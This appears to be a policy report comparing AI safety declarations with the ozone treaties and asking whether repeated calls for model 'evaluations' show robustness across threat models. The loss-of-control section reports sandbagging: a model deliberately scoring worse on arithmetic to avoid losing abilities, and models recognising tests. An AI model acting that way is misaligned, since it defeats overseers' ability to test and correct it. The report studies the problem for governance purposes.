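In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the layer and to cooperate on research. They did not limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals under most suspicion, because they could not agree how. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict aerosol sprays, as some of them had already done, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its own producers could meet easily.

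The negotiators therefore adopted the vague convention and, in a separate resolution, asked the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol and to hold a conference on it in 1987 if possible. The conference took place in Montreal that September. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries would freeze their consumption of five named CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century.

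The protocol supplied most of the six details. It named the chemicals, the countries that had to act, the dates and the percentages, and it required countries to report their figures to a secretariat every year. The negotiators postponed the procedure for dealing with countries that broke the rules. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

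A vague text can be a useful step if it keeps people negotiating, but climate policy shows that agreements can become specific and then loosen again. Governments agreed on a general climate convention in 1992 and added exact targets for industrialised countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, much as each company that signed the Seoul commitments chooses its own threshold.

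### AI texts that became more specific

#### The Hiroshima code

The G7's Hiroshima code was already fairly exact, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting scheme that made it easier to compare what companies do. Companies answer the same questions, such as how they assess risks, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

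The scheme specified who sees the result and gave companies a common format, but it did not add a standard to meet. A company can truthfully report that it does little about a particular risk and still have taken part properly.

#### Bletchley and the testing institutes

The Bletchley Declaration left open when and how anyone should test models. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes during the week of the summit. Other governments followed, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists institutes or similar bodies in the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

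The practice soon became more concrete than the declaration. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Britain had already set up a government taskforce on frontier AI earlier in 2023, which it turned into its AI Safety Institute, so it was going to test models whatever the Bletchley Declaration said. The vague declaration may have helped persuade other governments that they needed people who understood the subject. The institutes still can't stop a release, so their work has made it clearer who tests models but hasn't settled what follows from a bad result.

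#### The Singapore texts

Bengio and colleagues describe the 2025 Singapore Consensus as covering three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 version adds societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and misuse that nobody prevented.

It is more specific about which research matters most. For example, the contributors want tests of how a publicly downloadable model behaves after someone deliberately retrains it to do harm, and methods for removing dangerous knowledge so that it can't easily be put back. They also wrote a companion report with ten principles for AI agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and interruptibility, which means people can stop it.

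These principles are nearly specific enough for an engineer to check, and the report describes technical practices for them. The contributors acknowledge that some of these practices are much better developed than others, especially than methods for managing several agents that work together. They also call for "practical thresholds" for unacceptable risk from biological and chemical weapons, and for clear red lines on loss of control, but they set neither. Two years after Seoul, scientists were still asking for research that companies needed to set their thresholds well.

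#### From company frameworks to law

The biggest change has come through legislation. The EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI both require companies to have the kind of frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written voluntarily. Anthropic counts this as one of its policy's successes. The early frameworks probably helped, because lawmakers could point to companies that were already doing what the law would require.

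California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines could make vague promises enforceable, but they could also encourage companies to write vaguer ones. A company that promises to test every six months risks a fine if it takes seven, while a company that promises to test "regularly" has a much better defence.

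Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the documents it uses to meet its legal duties. This may let the policy be more ambitious, but outsiders have to read both to know what the company must do and what it only intends to do.

### Why didn't the Seoul thresholds become shared ones?

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that governments at Seoul had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Like the ozone negotiators, they had promised to work on a particular issue and had a next summit at which to settle it. But the Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, and the companies' own thresholds have not converged.

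This is partly because CFCs are easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. A government can count the tonnes of a chemical that its country makes and imports, but Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold the company had set.

Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but people who want a treaty don't agree on where to set the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to regulate models above 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, so the strictest threshold is 10,000 times lower than the loosest. All of them come from people worried about advanced AI, and the gap would presumably grow if companies joined the negotiations. The proposals also differ in how they would treat models above the threshold, which explains some of the gap but makes a compromise harder.

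Better evidence would help get signatories to act, even if it isn't conclusive. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, and the news increased public pressure for action. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, acting on a broader scientific case that the chemicals threatened the ozone layer.

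The protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily refuse to join and take over the market. American producers favoured an international agreement partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise impose limits on them alone. Anthropic made nearly the same argument for dropping its pause, saying that it can't accept a costly rule that its rivals can ignore.

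The Seoul companies had no such protection. A signatory that paused would have lost customers to one that didn't, and a company that never signed would have faced no consequences. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, warned that companies can choose which voluntary rules to follow. She thinks summits should lead to binding agreements.

A binding text can still be vague. Csernatoni's example is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty. She welcomes it but finds its wording on states' duties vague and its means of checking compliance weak. It resembles the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol.

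The ozone negotiators also had an organisation with a mandate to continue and a date for the next conference. The AI texts that became more specific usually had someone responsible for adding the details. The OECD wrote the questions for the Hiroshima code, and EU officials oversaw the drafting of the code of practice under a legal deadline. The shared Seoul thresholds had a target date but no comparable drafting body, and France, which hosted the next summit, had other priorities.

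## When does repetition show that a measure is robust across threat models?

Scientists often trust a result more when several different methods lead to it. The claim that the same AI safety measures recur because they are robust rests on similar reasoning. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when such agreement counts as evidence.

### Agreement between scientific models

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) made the idea well known. A faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some taking a lifetime each. Biologists therefore simplify, and they can't always tell whether a result comes from nature or from a simplification. Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a central biological assumption. If the models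 give similar results, the result is robust.

For example, he argued that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One of his models had only two kinds of environment and another had a continuous range. Both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a single gene that comes in two versions. All three supported the conclusion.

Levins also described a result that isn't robust. Two standard models imply that species that reproduce faster have smaller populations on average. The models agree because they share a flaw. In both, the number that makes a small population grow faster also makes an oversized one crash faster, which nobody had intended. Adding deaths from an outside predator can reverse the result.

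The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to instruments and experiments. His *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) explains why independence between methods matters. Suppose each of five methods misleads researchers one time in five. If the methods fail for unrelated reasons, all five will fail together only about once in 3,000 times. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, they could all fail together one time in five. Wimsatt calls agreement "illusory robustness" when researchers wrongly presume that their methods are independent.

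Biologists made this mistake in the 1950s and 1960s with the mesosome, a structure they thought they had found inside bacteria. They saw it under both electron and light microscopes, and in samples prepared in several ways. Most scientists now think the preparation created it (Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*).

### The objection that models share assumptions

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober published the best-known criticism of Levins in 1993. Levins had required his models to share a biological assumption, so they could not be fully independent. Orzack and Sober worried that agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks" and reveal nothing about the world (quoted in Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023, *Robustness analysis*).

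Defenders of robustness reasoning reply that varying the simplifications is still useful because it shows that a result doesn't depend on any one of them. But they want separate evidence for the assumption that all the models share. Houkes and colleagues find general agreement that robustness cannot confirm a result without such evidence, however many models produce it.

People who recommend testing AI models also share an assumption. Whether they fear bioterrorism or loss of control, they expect a competent test to reveal a dangerous ability. If some models can hide their abilities, this assumption is partly wrong, no matter how many people endorse testing.

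### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach thinks the debate has focused too much on independence. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains in water kept moving. He first suspected the unusual shape of the grains, but pollen from other plants moved too. To test whether something alive in the pollen caused the motion, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later researchers changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the cause must lie inside the liquid, as Einstein's theory of moving molecules implied.

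These experiments were convincing because each ruled out an explanation that had survived the earlier ones, even though many differed in only one respect and so were not very independent. For example, if the motion came from life in the pollen, powdered rock should have stayed still. On Schupbach's account, a new observation strengthens a hypothesis when the hypothesis predicts it and a surviving rival predicts the opposite, so testing a tenth kind of pollen would have added very little.

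Another loosely worded declaration in favour of evaluations is like another kind of pollen, because we would expect to see it whether the measure is robust or the word is merely vague. Different evidence would help to rule out each rival explanation:

- If signatories agree because the wording is loose, they should drop out when a drafter fills in the six details.
- If drafters copy earlier texts, people who haven't read those texts should propose different measures.
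- If signatories all fear the same danger, somebody who dismisses that danger should reject the measure.
- If signatories agree because the measure costs them nothing, support should fall among people who would have to pay for it.

Few of the existing texts provide such evidence. In the Seoul commitments, 16 companies agreed to all six details, but each company chose its own threshold. The scientists who wanted companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety agreed to a specific number, but they would not have had to pay for it themselves.

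### What a signature leaves out

A signature on a declaration doesn't show which threat model persuaded the signatory. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that, like the Bletchley Declaration, names both misuse and loss of control. A government that worried only about cyberattacks could have signed at Bletchley beside one that also worried about loss of control.

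Levins knew what each of his models assumed, so he could see that the result still held when he changed the assumptions. But a declaration lists the dangers and the measures together without saying which measure is supposed to deal with which danger. To repeat his method, someone would have to ask signatories which danger they had in mind, or work out directly whether a measure helps against each one.

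A government's signature is more like testimony than like a result derived from a model. Harris (2025) points out in *Robustness Reexamined* that an event alone doesn't explain why a news report of it exists, since the reporting process must also have worked. Similarly, a signature is good evidence that testing helps only if the government would have refused to sign had it thought otherwise. Many governments sign for diplomatic reasons, so it is often doubtful that they would have refused.

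China's support for testing does not show that it wants to test for the same risks as other signatories. In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Chinese government proposed a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Because the proposal came before the Bletchley Declaration, it looks like independent support for testing. But a Chinese security standard from 2024, which Wasil and Durgin also quote, lists content that "violates core Socialist values" among the main risks. It also warns about models that might deceive people or copy themselves. Chinese and British officials may therefore agree on some tests, while Chinese officials also expect tests for political content that the British would not consider a safety issue.

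### How much the scientists' texts overlap

The scientists' texts are closely related. Song and colleagues say the 2025 Singapore Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. They modelled the Consensus's structure on that report and adopted the report's definition of an AI system. Bengio also sat on the eight-person committee that planned the Singapore text, and Sören Mindermann, one of its five writing coordinators, listed the report as one of his affiliations.

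All eight members of that committee later joined the 14-member steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Four of the other six had contributed to the 2025 text in other roles, so only Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen were new. Wasil and Durgin name five major signatories of the 2024 Dialogues statement. Four of them are the scientists who link the 2025 committee to the first International Dialogue, and the fifth, HongJiang Zhang, shares his name with a contributor to the 2025 Singapore text.

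The connections extend to governments and companies. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, so governments helped bring about a text that now seems to give them outside support, though they did not write its findings. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to the 2025 Singapore text as individuals, as did people from the public testing institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea.

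Overlap doesn't make the recommendations wrong. Bengio may have good reasons for recommending testing in several texts, but his later signatures add little evidence to the first. The 100 or so people who commented on the 2025 draft provided a more independent check, since they could have objected. However, the organisers wanted the text to contain "points of broad consensus", so items that many participants disliked would probably have disappeared or become vaguer, and the remaining items would look like matters on which everyone agreed.

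### How much should repetition change our minds?

An example with invented figures shows how wording and overlap affect the strength of the evidence. Suppose a measure is either robust or merely vague, meaning it isn't robust and appears in documents only because its wording is loose. Suppose also that we initially consider the two equally likely.

If the wording is loose, signatories give up little by accepting a measure, so a robust measure might appear in any given text with probability 0.9 and a merely vague one with probability 0.8. Each independent text that lists the measure then multiplies the odds that it is robust by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Starting from even odds, five such texts raise them to 1.125⁵, about 1.8 to 1, which increases the probability of robustness from 0.5 to only 0.64.

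If each text instead spells out the measure in detail, signatories will be more reluctant to accept it. A robust measure might then appear with probability 0.6, and one that had relied on loose wording with probability 0.2, giving a likelihood ratio of 3. Five independent texts give odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1, so the probability of robustness is above 0.99. A precise measure appears less often than a vague one, but each appearance is much stronger evidence of robustness.

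We can multiply the ratios only if the texts are conditionally independent. As Stegenga and Menon explain, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning about one piece of evidence must not change the probability of the next. AI declarations fail this condition because a drafter who has just read a text that lists evaluations is more likely to list them too, whether or not they work.

As a rough correction for answers that resemble one another, survey statisticians treat n answers as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between them. If r is 0.5, five texts count as about 1.7 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI declarations, and the formula was designed for averages rather than likelihood ratios, so the results below are only illustrative.

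| Wording | Likelihood ratio per text | One text | Five overlapping texts, worth about 1.7 | Five independent texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1.125 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Precise | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | above 0.99 |

Five overlapping, loosely worded texts barely change the starting probability of 0.5. A single precise text changes it more than five independent loose ones do. According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, agreement can raise our confidence a little even without independence, but high confidence requires showing that the false assumptions are independent.

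Omissions also affect the odds that a measure is robust. Under the loose wording, a text leaves out a robust measure with probability 0.1 and a merely vague one with probability 0.2, so each omission halves the odds and cancels nearly six mentions. Seven of the eight texts compared at the start of this report name evaluations. Even if the texts were all independent, the odds would be 1.125⁷ × 0.5, or about 1.14 to 1, and the probability of robustness would be 0.53. This estimate is probably too low, because the text that leaves out evaluations is the 2025 Paris statement, whose organisers had little interest in the subject. A more careful calculation would use different probabilities for each host.

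Precise wording alone doesn't show that a measure is robust. A signatory may accept an exact rule because somebody else will have to obey it. In that case, a measure that isn't robust might appear with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, and five independent precise texts would raise the probability of robustness to only 0.71. The best evidence would be a precise clause signed by people who would lose something if it proved useless.

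### Four versions of testing

Another approach is to ignore the signatures and ask whether the measure works under each threat model. The documents focus mostly on misuse and loss of control. A third threat is a race, in which companies or countries neglect safety because each fears that a rival will get ahead. A race mostly makes the other two dangers more likely, but a measure could reduce those two dangers and still make the race worse.

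The table compares four versions of testing. In the basic version, the developer tests its own model before release and decides for itself what to do about the result. Each of the other versions changes one feature of the basic version.

| Version of testing | Misuse | Loss of control | Race between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | some help | little help, because it comes late | little help; may penalise careful companies |
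| Before internal use | little help, except against theft and insiders | much help, if the test works | little help, because rivals can't check it |
| By outsiders | some help, with harder tests | some help | some help, because rivals can believe the result |
| With a duty to stop | much help | little help, because it comes late | much help if it binds everyone; harmful if it binds one company |

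#### Misuse

Testing a model shortly before release makes sense, since most attackers get access only once it is released. But a company that isn't obliged to act on a bad result may release the model anyway, so a duty to stop adds a lot.

Outsiders may test for misuse better than the developer does. Song and colleagues want testers to keep their materials secure so that developers can't train models to pass, which is easier when an outsider holds the test. Government experts may also know more about weapons than a software company does. But testers ideally need a copy of the model without safeguards, and a thief could steal it from them. Song and colleagues call for secure testing facilities partly to prevent model theft.

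Testing before internal use does much less against misuse, because the company's employees are a small group who already work under its supervision. The testing would matter if one of them were the attacker, or if someone stole the model before its release.

#### Loss of control

In 2023 Bengio told the US Senate that an AI system could acquire the equivalent of a survival objective if its goals implied keeping itself running. Such a system could cause trouble as soon as the company's staff start using it, which is a reason to test it before internal use.

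However, models can behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The cars' software recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse on arithmetic questions after it read that a high score would lead its developer to remove some of its abilities.

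This finding weakens every version of testing under this threat model. A good result may mean that the model is harmless, or that it recognised the test. A duty to stop could make the problem worse, because it gives the company a reason to choose an easier test and gives a model with the goal of staying in use a reason to hide what it can do.

Outsiders can reduce the company's temptation to accept a reassuring result, and they may invent tests that the model hasn't seen before. But the model may recognise their tests too, and outsiders usually know less about how the company trained it.

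The test itself can be dangerous, as the incidents behind the Finnish-Norwegian call showed, so a test before internal use is worth running only under strong containment.

#### A race between developers

In a race, a company that takes a voluntary test seriously is at a disadvantage, because a careless rival can release its model sooner. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. A weak test that takes an afternoon would hardly slow anyone down, but it would not make the race safer.

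Testing before internal use is particularly hard to sustain. Companies increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones, so each week spent testing delays work that might put them ahead. A company could also skip the test without its competitors knowing.

Outside testers can help here, because a company has little reason to believe a rival's claim to test its models thoroughly, but more reason to believe a report by an independent team. If each company can see that the others are being careful, it has less reason to hurry. Rivals may also be willing to share their methods. Song and colleagues compare this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information while competing for customers.

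A duty to stop has the largest effect on a race, but whether it helps depends on which developers it binds. If every leading developer must stop after a bad result, none of them gains by ignoring the danger. If only one must stop, the others take the lead, and they may be less careful. A national law has the same weakness when rivals abroad can continue.

### Does any one version help under every threat model?

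For each of the three threat models in the table, at least one version of testing gives some help, but no version gives clear help under all three. Having a version that helps under each threat model doesn't imply that any single version helps under all of them.

"Evaluations" can look robust across threat models even when no single version is. A biosecurity expert might support outside testing before release, a researcher who fears loss of control might support tests before internal use, and a government that fears a race might want a duty to stop that binds everyone. Each may be right about the danger they have in mind. They can all sign a sentence in favour of evaluations without endorsing what the others want, so they agree on a principle but not on an action.

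A combined version would do better because it would help under all three threat models. Outsiders would test a model before the developer's staff use it and again before release, the developer could not proceed after a bad result, and the rule would bind every company able to build such a model. Models that hide their abilities would still be a problem. This version would also be expensive and slow, and governments would need a way to check compliance in other countries.

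The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in 2023 wanted something close to this. Wasil and Durgin quote the scientists' recommendation that developers show regulators, before deployment and during training, that their systems will not cross red lines. Crossing one should "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies. This proposal requires the developer to prove that a system is safe enough, whereas most declarations require a tester to find evidence that it is dangerous. This helps if a model can hide its abilities, because a test that finds nothing would not be enough to prove the system safe.

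No government has adopted the Ditchley version, and even the September 2026 call left out what should happen after a bad result. The most plausibly robust version of testing therefore has far fewer supporters than "evaluations" in general, and a government's signature on a declaration in favour of evaluations doesn't show that it supports this version.

### The case for a shared core

The objection to this argument is that it demands too much of a declaration. In all four versions, somebody tests the model and learns something about it, and that information could be useful whichever danger turns out to be real. Signatories who want different kinds of tests may still sincerely agree on this much, and a vague word may accurately describe what they agree on.

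Levins similarly varied the details of his models to find a result that depended only on what they had in common. If testing helps a little under misuse, loss of control and a race, no matter who does it or when, then the word "evaluations" refers to the robust part and omits the disputed details. A loose agreement would then be worth having now, and governments could argue about the details while companies gained experience.

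The argument is fairly persuasive for misuse. Even a modest test may reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, and a company will often fix a problem that would embarrass it. The argument is less persuasive for loss of control, because a model may pass by recognising the test. It is also less persuasive for a race, because a voluntary test may mainly slow down the company that runs it properly.

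The core can also do harm if people trust a weak test too much. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that monitoring after release prevents half of the resulting disasters. With monitoring alone, five models cause a disaster. Now suppose that companies add a test that catches four of the dangerous models, which they withhold. If companies keep monitoring, three of the six that pass cause a disaster. If they treat a pass as proof of safety and stop monitoring, all six do, one more than with no test.

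The value of the core therefore depends on what companies do after a model passes a test, as well as after it fails one. Britain's testing institute doesn't certify models as safe, and a declaration could follow its example by stating in one sentence that passing a test is no reason to relax other safeguards.
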